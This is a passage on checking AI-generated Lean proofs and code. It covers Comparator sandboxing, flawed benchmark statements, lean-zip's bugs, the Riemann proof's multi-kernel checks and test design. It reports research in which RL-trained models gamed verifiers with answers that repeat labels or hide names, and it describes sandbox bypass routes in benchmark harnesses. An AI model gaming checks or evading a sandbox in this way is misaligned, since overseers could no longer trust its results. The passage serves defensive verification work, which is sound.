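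On a computer without landrun, Comparator can run with its sandbox disabled, using a stand-in script that the project includes for development. The comparison, the axiom check and the kernel still work, so a changed "+" would still fail. But the solution's code then runs with all the user's permissions and could alter the exporter, or Comparator itself, before the check finishes. This risk is small for authors checking their own work, but disabling the sandbox is a poor choice when checking the output of a search process, which may contain code that nobody has read.

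Users can also lose the sandbox without knowing it. In its "best-effort" setting, Landrun runs the program with no protection and gives no warning if the Linux system lacks the necessary feature.

### Comparator on a public leaderboard

Lean's developers now use Comparator for their own benchmark of hard formalization problems, *Lean Eval*, which counts a problem as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the submission. Solvers can edit only their own proof files. A fixed file connects their theorem to the trusted statement, and the benchmark supplies fresh copies of this file and the build settings for each run.

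The benchmark's security notes from May 2026 describe how its maintainers test the sandbox. In one test, a fake submission tries to write to five places, and the test passes only if the one permitted write, inside the build folder, succeeds and the other four fail. This would expose a silent failure of landrun. Another test plants fake passwords in the surrounding system and checks that the submission can't read them. The maintainers also tried to leave a program running after the build to swap the compiled solution before the exporter read it, but the sandbox would not let the submission start any program except Lean.

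LeanEval's notes also record a mistake by the maintainers. Before Comparator starts, a script prepares the project outside the sandbox, so it must never build anything the submitter controls. A change in April 2026 broke this rule, and the maintainers reversed it in May. Comparator worked as designed, but the script had given submissions a way to bypass the sandbox. The notes do not record anyone using this bypass.

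At that time the benchmark used landrun and ran only the official kernel, which its notes listed as a weakness. It now requires both the official kernel and nanoda to accept every solution, and it has replaced landrun with bubblewrap, another Linux sandbox. Lean's standard installation now includes Comparator, the exporter and both kernels, so solvers who want to check their work only have to install the sandbox, though they still need Linux.

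PutnamBench's leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions. Axiom Math's online proof-checking service includes a tool, *comparator*, that runs Comparator as a slower and more thorough alternative to the usual check, but the tool supports only Lean 4.21.0. The Lean Language Reference suggests that Comparator should be necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. That advice is hard to reconcile with the manual's classification of unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, because a model in training can earn a reward on every problem.

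## What if the statement being proved is wrong?

Comparator checks every submission against the trusted statement of the theorem, even if that statement is wrong. A formal statement can leave out a condition, contradict itself or be far easier than the original problem, and even a perfect kernel will accept a valid proof of it. A search process receives the same reward for that proof as for a real solution.

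### Subtraction that stops at zero

The equation x² = 61y² + 1 has solutions in positive whole numbers, but they are hard to find by trial and error. The smallest is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Suppose someone moves every term to one side before translating the problem into Lean:

```
theorem pell_61 : ∃ x y : Nat,
    0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 61 * y ^ 2 + 1 - x ^ 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨8, 1, by decide⟩
```

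The proof uses x = 8 and y = 1. In ordinary arithmetic, 61 + 1 − 64 is −2, but Lean's natural numbers (`Nat`) have no negative values, so the subtraction gives 0 and the equation holds. The proof is valid and uses no suspicious axiom. Lean would reject it if the statement used integers (`Int`) instead.

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so its library assigns values to cases that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. In ordinary mathematics no number satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does. The logic remains sound because the library's theorems about division include the conditions they need, but these conventions cause trouble when a person or model writes a statement as if the usual definitions applied.

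The same convention can make an easy exercise impossible. One problem in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean problems, compares the numbers a² + 1 with the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the first formula gives 2, 5, 10 and so on, and the second gives all of these as well as 1. But b² − 4b is negative when b is 1, 2 or 3, and Lean replaces it with zero, so the second formula gives only 5, 10, 17 and so on. The formal statement is false because the second formula no longer produces 2.

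If a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, a prover can prove it without solving the intended problem. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, once included an olympiad problem about an infinite sequence of letters that repeats every N steps and no sooner. The formal translation required that no number smaller than N be a period. Zero is smaller than N, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of zero steps, so no sequence meets the requirement. A prover can derive a contradiction from it and then prove anything. The fix is to exclude only *positive* periods smaller than N.

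### An audit of five benchmarks

The last two examples come from the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, which covered FormalMath, CombiBench, miniF2F, ProofNet (371 undergraduate problems) and DeepSeek's ProverBench (325 problems). People have copied, ported and corrected several of these, so the audit included 13 versions with about 10,000 statements in total.

The auditors wrote programs that search Lean statements for risky expressions. When one of these programs finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and it issues a warning only if it fails. Others try small values in search of a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Together they produced 4,833 findings, mostly of these kinds:

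| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Natural-number subtraction that may stop at zero | 796 |
| Function such as a square root, possibly used outside its usual domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division that drops the remainder | 538 |
| Statement declared as an axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Only 398 of the findings came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault. About half of those appear to be ProverBench statements declared as axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving. This is a serious fault in a benchmark, but not a mistranslation. Most of the other findings are warnings that someone still has to check. The auditors labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. The totals are not error rates, because one statement can trigger several warnings and miniF2F alone appears in seven versions.

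Programs like these can't detect that a translation has left something out. One olympiad problem in miniF2F requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but a widely used translation includes only the inequality. Sometimes the error is in the original text. A ProverBench problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy has two variables swapped in its general solution, so an accurate translation would preserve the error.

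To look for errors in meaning, the auditors gave language models 92 labeled problems and asked about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its flags were correct. Such models can help human reviewers decide what to read first, but can't replace them.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, including in the audit itself. One of its main examples is a ProofNet exercise about linear maps whose translation omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The audit treats this condition as necessary for the theorem to be true, but the theorem holds for every vector space if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean does. The translation is therefore true and more general than the textbook version.

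Faulty statements can raise or lower a benchmark's scores. The auditors ran two provers on 20 statements with proven faults, before and after correcting them. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and provers did worse on ProofNet after its weakened statements were repaired. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

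### Proofs of easier problems

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) measured how much credit provers were getting for solving easier problems than the originals. They used a model to translate competition problems from ordinary language into Lean, had human experts pick a faithful translation of each, and passed it to a prover. They counted the proofs that Lean accepted, and separately counted those whose statements also matched the original problem without greatly simplifying it.

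They ran this on the original miniF2F and on two corrected versions. One keeps the known answers in the statements. The other is closer to the real competitions, so the prover may have to choose or find the answer itself. These are the results for the strongest pair of models, Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2-7B, on the test problems:

| Version of miniF2F | Lean accepts the proof | The proof also matches the original problem |
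|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, answers given | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition style | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, more than a third of the accepted proofs were for problems much easier than the ones in the competition, so no prover had to cheat to get these points. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements, 16 of which had been unprovable.

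They also found that automatic judges were far too lenient about translations. One approved about 97% of the output of a translator called Herald, while human reviewers approved about 66%. If developers use such a judge to build a training set, roughly a third of its statements could be wrong without their knowing.

### AlphaProof's use of faulty statements

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped achieve a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), trained on statements that might be wrong in this way. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. The training system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. A mistranslated statement was still a valid exercise in logic, and AlphaProof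 could learn how to disprove statements from the false ones. The system did not return to statements that AlphaProof had disproved, and it gave low priority to those AlphaProof could prove every time.

This works for training because the aim is to get better at proving whatever statement comes up, but measuring success requires statements that match the problems. The team therefore corrected its copy of miniF2F, removing false statements and contradictory hypotheses, and had faults in PutnamBench fixed at the source. For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand, but they did not manage to translate one combinatorics problem within the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on three of the five.

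Before the competition, a panel of Lean experts had reviewed the translator's work on 50 earlier IMO problems. They judged 60% of the translations correct, with accuracy ranging from 81% in algebra to 33% in combinatorics. Combinatorics problems often describe games or arrangements that have no ready-made definition in Lean's library, which probably explains much of the difference.

### lean-zip and the limits of its theorem

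Verified software has the same weakness, since a proof about a program covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, pointed out that AI was rewriting much of the world's software while nobody formally verified the result (de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*). lean-zip was an answer to this. AI agents rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved a theorem about it:

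decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than one gibibyte.

In *Lean*, slides for a May 2026 talk, de Moura called this round-trip correctness at every compression level. In a later form of the theorem, in slides from Lean (2026), the caller can set the size limit.

The theorem is useful, but a program whose compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. The project's other proofs covered the compression format and its checksums, but not the code that opens ZIP archives.

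In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the false Collatz disproof to a small proof of False, had a Claude agent attack the program for a weekend. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, describes removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know that the code was verified. The agent ran about 105 million tests with automatically altered inputs and found two bugs:

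- The archive reader trusted the file size given in a ZIP header. A tiny file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime miscalculated the memory needed for an extremely large array. The sum passed the largest number the machine could store and started again near zero, so the program could write far beyond the small space it had received.

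Lean 4.29.1 fixed the runtime bug (Lean, 2026), which had affected every Lean 4 program that read files in this way.

Commenters on Hacker News objected to Gopinathan's title, arguing that the proved code had no bugs and that the runtime was never part of the claim, just as a fault in Java's runtime is not a fault in a Java program. Others answered that users run the whole program and lose their data whichever layer fails. The objection to the title is right about the theorem, and Gopinathan draws the same boundary in the post. It is a weaker defense of the project's publicity, because the archive reader was lean-zip's own code and de Moura wrote in slides, without mentioning an exception, that the AI had "proved the code correct".

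Gopinathan considers it more remarkable that lean-zip's own code had no memory faults. Lean as a programming language is probably much of the reason, because the archive reader's own code had no memory faults either, and no theorems had been proved about it. The tests looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they are weaker evidence of whether the proofs prevented wrong output.

### Ways to check what a statement means

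Researchers measure other methods against expert review, but its own error rate is largely unknown. Ospanov and colleagues checked every statement in their corrected versions of miniF2F by hand, yet the later audit found counterexamples to three statements in each. Review is also hard to scale. In the forum discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Timothy Chow said that many people can check the statement of a famous conjecture once, but he thought an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean versions of an ordinary paper's lemmas match the text.

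A prover can do some of the reviewing by trying to prove the statement's negation. It can also keep the hypotheses and try to prove False from them. With enough searching, these tests would give the following results:

| Statement | Provable? | Negation provable? | False provable from the hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | Yes | No |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes |
| True but too weak | Yes | No | No |
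| True and as intended | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows are identical, so trying to prove or disprove a true statement can't show that it is too weak. Someone has to compare the statement with the intended problem.

Disproof has been tested on the 2024 IMO, where four problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A language model supplied 500 candidate answers for each. Hubert and colleagues report results for three of the four problems. Given ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the third, which was the hardest problem of the competition. A failed attempt at disproof is therefore weak evidence that a hard statement is true.

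A surprisingly easy proof can also reveal a fault in the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 from a collection of Paul Erdős's open problems. Until then, nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the one Erdős intended.

Testing a definition on known cases can expose faults before any search begins. In the CombiBench example, a reviewer could try to prove that the sequence abababab… repeats every two steps and no sooner. The proof would fail for a shift of zero steps, where the definition is wrong. Similarly, asking whether a useless program would satisfy lean-zip's theorem shows that the theorem does not require compression. There seem to be no published figures on how many faults such tests catch.

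Proving that two formulations are equivalent is a stronger check if at least one of them is trustworthy. To improve their translator, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove each new translation equivalent to an expert's version, then trained the translator on the successes. But a prover can show that any two true theorems are logically equivalent by proving each one separately, even if they are as unrelated as "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem. AlphaProof's small computing budget for the comparison makes this less likely for hard problems but not for easy ones. The translator's 60% success rate measures the whole process, so it doesn't show how reliable the equivalence test was.

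Many people have already used the definitions in a shared library such as Mathlib, so if one were wrong, some expected theorem about it would probably have failed. Joseph Myers, another participant in Rute's discussion, noted that Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures still relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code outside Mathlib. Myers wanted to move the generally useful definitions into the library, with enough basic theorems about each to show that it means what its author intended. Again, nobody appears to have measured how much this reduces errors. A shared definition can still be the wrong one for a particular problem, and Mathlib's definitions change over time, so a benchmark has to record which version it uses.

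## How was the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. Nobody had read the whole proof, so they relied almost entirely on the defenses described so far. This is the fullest recorded use of those defenses together.

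The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes can stray from its average trend.

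Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. A fake proof would therefore reach the conclusion they expected, so its result would not arouse immediate suspicion the way a disproof of the Collatz conjecture does.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean (listed in Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*)? The two communities answered the same four questions in their joint statement.

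### From source code to plain data

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to the summary in Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Sutherland compiled them all without an error. Compiling catches ordinary mistakes, such as an invalid step or a reference to a nonexistent lemma, but it would not have caught a false axiom, a redefined term, or a theorem that code had inserted without a kernel check.

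A replay through the official kernel catches inserted theorems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed this test too. Replaying one module at a time assumes that its imports are correct, which is safe once every module has been replayed. But such a replay normally reads Lean's compiled files, which can contain malformed objects like the negative "natural number" in Hanson's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

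The verifiers therefore also converted the proof to an export file and ran several checkers on it. The joint statement, quoted in Mint (2026), calls the export "inert" because it contains none of the author's code for a checker to run. The file is 61,570,595,788 bytes, about ten times the size of Mathlib's export. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that dozens of people built the library over the weekend and got a file of exactly this size. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on an offline machine matched it byte for byte.

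A match like this makes a disk error, a damaged download or a compromised build machine very unlikely. The offline rebuild also shows that the code did not fetch anything from the internet while it compiled. Malicious code that behaved identically on every machine would still produce identical files, so the verifiers needed the checkers that read the export to guard against such code.

### Five checkers and two unfinished runs

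| Checker | Input | Result by 22 November | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Each module separately | Accepted all 175,187 | None given |
| Official kernel | Full export | Still running | None given |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted | "3 minutes 15 seconds" |
| con-ron | Export | Accepted | None given |
| lean4lean | Each module separately | Accepted all 175,187 | None given |

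nanoda, the independent kernel in Rust, used 80 processor threads. The time for con-leche is probably a misprint. On Mathlib, con-leche needs 17.0 minutes of processor time, slightly more than nanoda, and the Riemann export is more than ten times as large. At the same rate it would take about three hours, so the log may well have given 3 hours 15 minutes.

lean4lean stopped on five modules when it reached a limit on the number of computing steps. Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again, and they passed. A checker that runs out of steps has not found a mistake, so this is no mark against the proof.

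Two kernels accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because it exploited a different bug in each. For these checks to miss a false proof, every program in the table would have to accept it, including two that have correctness proofs.

The communities issued their certificate on 21 November at 13:55, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. Some of the full replays were still running when Sutherland updated the log more than a day later. The two unfinished checks were the official kernel's run on the full export and an end-to-end check, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

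The first of these would mostly have repeated earlier work, since the official kernel had accepted every module and other kernels had accepted the export. An end-to-end check runs the whole procedure at once, so it also tests the connections between stages. It could show, for example, that someone had built the export from a different version of the source, though the byte-for-byte rebuild already covered much of that risk. Certifying the proof before these runs finished was reasonable, but anyone following the same procedure on a proof with fewer completed checks should wait for them.

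### Was it the right theorem?

The library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a hidden "sorry", an answer taken from compiled code, and an added axiom stating that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The main theorem proves a definition that was already in Mathlib. Written slightly more simply, it is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
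    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The true function has no finite value at 1, so Mathlib supplies one, and excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

The definition comes from *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), which predates Alpöge's release by more than a year, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof. The same project used its zeta and L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem that certain sequences, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, contain infinitely many primes. A seriously wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail.

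Comparator and a similar function in con-leche confirmed that the five theorems match their intended statements. Both tools would have caught a file that redefined `riemannZeta`, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did with "divides", but they could not have caught a mistake in Mathlib's own definition, because they use Mathlib as the trusted copy.

Sutherland addressed that gap by using the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Some equivalents need no complex numbers at all. One concerns σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n, and the sum H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if

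σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln(H)

for every positive whole number n. If Lean proves a statement like this, the hypothesis follows from a published theorem, even if Mathlib's zeta function has a flaw. A reader then has to check only the definitions of divisors, sums and logarithms.

The other main theorems extend the result to all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences like the one above. The certificate does not extend to broader families of L-functions.

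### Checkers that come with a correctness proof

Unlike a set of tests, a correctness proof has to cover every possible input. If the program handles one case wrongly, the proof cannot be completed for that case, and the person writing it learns where the bug is.

Carneiro's lean4lean was the first serious attempt to verify the Lean 4 kernel. Carneiro formalized the rules of Lean's logic in Lean, proved theorems about those rules, and then proved that parts of the kernel follow them. The work exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel.

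The proof about lean4lean is incomplete, however, and it addresses only part of the problem. A checker can fail either because a programming error lets it accept a step that the rules forbid, or because the rules themselves allow a contradiction. Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's rules are consistent was a mathematical argument on paper, and *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the summary of a January talk, noted that nobody had yet formalized it.

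By November, con-leche and con-ron offered more. con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust. The joint statement credits both with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, and presents this as an answer to worries about flaws in Lean's logic as well as in its code. (ENTER.CO gives nanoda the same credit, but the statement names con-leche and con-ron.)

A program that rejected every proof would also satisfy this guarantee, so whether con-leche and con-ron are useful has to be tested separately. The Lean Kernel Arena provides such a test. In late November, each of them rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs, accepted 144 of the 150 valid ones, and declined to judge the other nine.

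Two of the invalid files that the verified checkers declined to examine contain attempts to derive a contradiction from definitions that Lean marks as "unsafe" or "partial". Two of the declined valid files use unusual numbering for their entries, and another is a large project called cedar, so a user with a valid proof may still need a different kernel. Both verified checkers are faster than the official kernel, and con-ron checks Mathlib in 9.6 minutes of processor time.

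#### What the correctness proof still assumes

The theorem about con-leche cannot rest on Lean's logic alone, because a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel proved this result, his second incompleteness theorem, in 1931.

Suppose that Lean could prove, without any further assumption, the statement

"con-leche never accepts a proof of False."

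con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, and it also accepts an export of con-leche itself, which the Arena uses as a test. A contradiction in the logic these files use would give con-leche a proof of False to accept. The statement would therefore imply that this logic is consistent, and the logic would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that can happen only if the logic is inconsistent, in which case the guarantee is worthless.

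A weaker claim, that con-leche accepts only what Lean's rules allow, avoids the problem because it leaves open whether those rules are sound. The stronger claim, which includes soundness, needs an assumption from outside Lean's logic. A natural choice is that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, the very large infinities in Carneiro's consistency result. Set theory with this assumption is strong enough to build a model of Lean's whole logic, meaning a mathematical structure in which everything Lean proves is true. No computer check can remove the need for such an assumption, but few mathematicians would expect this one to lead to a contradiction, and relying on it is much safer than relying on thousands of lines of C++ to be free of bugs.

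The remaining assumptions are more practical. The theorem is about con-leche's Lean source code, but the program that runs is the machine code Lean's compiler produced from it. Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on this kind of difference. con-leche also uses Lean's runtime, where a memory counter could once overflow. con-ron depends on Rust's compiler instead, so running both programs protects against a fault in either compiler. con-ron's proof also assumes that its mathematical description of the Rust code matches the code itself.

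Each checker also has a parser, which turns 61.6 billion bytes of text into terms. If the parser misreads the file, the verified part may correctly check the wrong theorem. The checkers reject files with unusual numbering, which helps because a strict parser has fewer cases to get wrong. Memory and processors can also fail. Repeating the checks on different machines makes an accidental fault an unlikely explanation for the result, and takes much less work than trying to prove anything about the hardware.

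### Does Lean vouch for itself?

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular", but gives two replies to that concern. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Also, a proof checker applies fixed rules, while a model like Claude is statistical, so the two should not make the same kind of mistake.

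The second reply is true but doesn't settle the matter, because a checker that applies fixed rules can still contain a bug, and a search process can find it without sharing the checker's mistakes. The first reply is better, although separate kernels have failed on the same inputs before. Understanding AI argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is right for mistakes in the checking, but a wrong definition could go undetected even if every kernel were perfect, so the comparison and the equivalent statements were also needed.

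One circularity remains, because con-leche's correctness proof is itself a Lean proof. If Lean's official kernel had accepted an invalid proof of con-leche's correctness, that proof would guarantee nothing.

This circularity is less damaging than it sounds. The correctness proof is about a checker, not the zeta function, and Alpöge's search did not produce it. For the circularity to hide an error, a bug would have to invalidate the correctness proof, and the Riemann proof would have to exploit a hole in con-leche that the false guarantee concealed and also get past the other kernels. The correctness proof also stays the same, so people can go on examining it for years, while each new mathematical proof has to be examined from scratch.

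Other kernels can also check con-leche. The official kernel accepts the Arena's export of con-leche after 3.6 minutes of processor time, nanoda accepts it in less than half that time, and lean4lean takes about 65% longer than the official kernel. Using several kernels reduces the reliance on any one program, but all of them implement Lean's logic. A correctness proof in a different proof assistant, such as Isabelle, would be less circular, though someone would still have to trust that system's kernel and axioms.

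These automatic checks matter more because the library is so large. People could find the trick in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but an exploit hidden in 175,187 modules would be much harder to find by reading. There is no sign of one, and Sutherland, whom Xataka quotes from *Scientific American*, put the chance of anything odd at "approximately zero". The separate kernels, the two correctness proofs and the checks on the statement support that judgement.

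### Correct, but not yet understood

Human referees have offered less certainty about long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% certain. Hales spent from 2003 to 2014 producing a version that a computer could check. For the Riemann hypothesis, the computer-checked version came first.

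A kernel's verdict establishes that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. That includes Alpöge, who admits he has not mastered some of the mathematics it uses.

Alpöge's announcement sketches the proof's starting point. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for simpler objects called function fields, and Sergei Stepanov found an unusually elementary proof of it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, gives extracts in which Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's. Stepanov's method counts how many times a function vanishes at a point, which involves something like taking a derivative, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Drawing on ideas from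 a simpler test case, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repeated vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of √X steps when studying primes up to X.

Alpöge had also said that a version in ordinary language would fill more than 250,000 pages. Several news outlets repeated the figure, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later explained it was a joke. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and suggested that much of it might be unnecessary.

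Untidy code makes the argument harder to learn from, because readers cannot easily tell which of the 175,187 modules contain the new ideas. It is not evidence against the proof, since even a useless lemma has to pass the kernel and the main theorem does not depend on it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods. Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a separate proof without AI, in a 940-page manuscript that he considers far from ready. If it succeeds, it would confirm the theorem without relying on Lean.

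The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

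## Can test inputs be chosen so that wrong programs fail?

Most programs come without a proof, so a harness must test them on a limited number of inputs. Fixed inputs that the search process can see are the weakest choice, because a program can pass by storing the answers. Random inputs expose errors that affect many inputs but miss rare ones. Held-out inputs show whether a program works beyond the cases used to select it, but only as long as the results don't influence the search. For some mathematical problems, the harness can calculate a bound that covers every input, so a wrong candidate can't pass by failing only on untested inputs.

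### Learning the answers instead of the rule

Suppose a task asks for a program that squares a number, and the harness always tests it on 2, 3 and 10. A program that returns 4, 9 and 100 for those inputs and 0 for everything else passes every test. Ray warns that a checker that runs only visible tests can reward such code during training.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary checker applies the answer to the same trains and compares the results with the labels, so it also accepts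 "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which only repeats the labels.

The second check uses a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list of names fails because the copy has no train0. This check doesn't reject correct answers, since new names have no effect on a rule that doesn't mention names.

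Models not trained by reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never gave an answer that passed only the first check. The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models did so 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers listed the trains openly, while others put the names of particular cars inside something that looked like a general rule. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal the shortcut. However, the puzzle asks for a rule, so an answer that looks like one is weak evidence of concealment.

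These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the team also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the two scores appeared at about step 250 and grew to 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500, according to Gupta and Joshi. With the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though only for one kind of puzzle.

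Renaming closes only one loophole. A model could still list each eastbound train's exact combination of colours and lengths, and this list would pass both checks because the renamed copy keeps those properties. Testing the list on new trains would usually expose the problem.

### What extra tests find in ordinary code

For ordinary programs, researchers can add tests and count how many accepted solutions then fail, or search for wrong solutions that still pass. Gupta and Joshi collect several such results for HumanEval, for a similar set of Python exercises called MBPP, and for two sets of repair tasks from real software projects:

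| Benchmark | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Used 80 times as many tests | Pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9% |
| MBPP | Compared the original tests with an extended set | The original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that the extended tests rejected |
| SWE-bench Verified | Searched for wrong repairs that pass | Found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks |
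| R2E-Gym | Searched for wrong repairs that pass | Found one for at least 25.0% of the tasks |

On 18.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, a single attempt found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%, so the single-attempt rate understates what a search can do. These figures measure how often a search could find a passing wrong repair, not how often a model trying to fix the software would submit one.

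The MBPP figure probably overstates the problem. When researchers inspected programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, about half were correct and had failed because the extended tests were too strict. Language models often make this mistake when writing tests. In one study of repair tasks, 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote were defective and rejected the known correct repair. A harness should therefore run every new test on a trusted solution before using it to reject other programs.

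Weak tests can also make training look more successful than it is. Training with MBPP tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.2 points. An audit of just 16 sample programs per task predicted the tasks on which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances.

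### How many random inputs are enough?

A program can't store the answers to inputs that the harness draws at random after the program is finished. If the program is wrong on a fraction d of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is

(1 − d)^n.

With d = 1%, the program passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 500 tests only 0.7% of the time.

Running 500 random tests may be enough to check one program, but not to check the output of a search. If a search produces a million programs that are each wrong on 1% of inputs, about 6,600 of them will pass all 500 tests. Bringing the expected number below one takes about 1,375 tests. The search will also produce programs with rarer errors, which are more likely to pass. A program that is wrong on one input in 100,000 passes all 1,375 tests 98.6% of the time.

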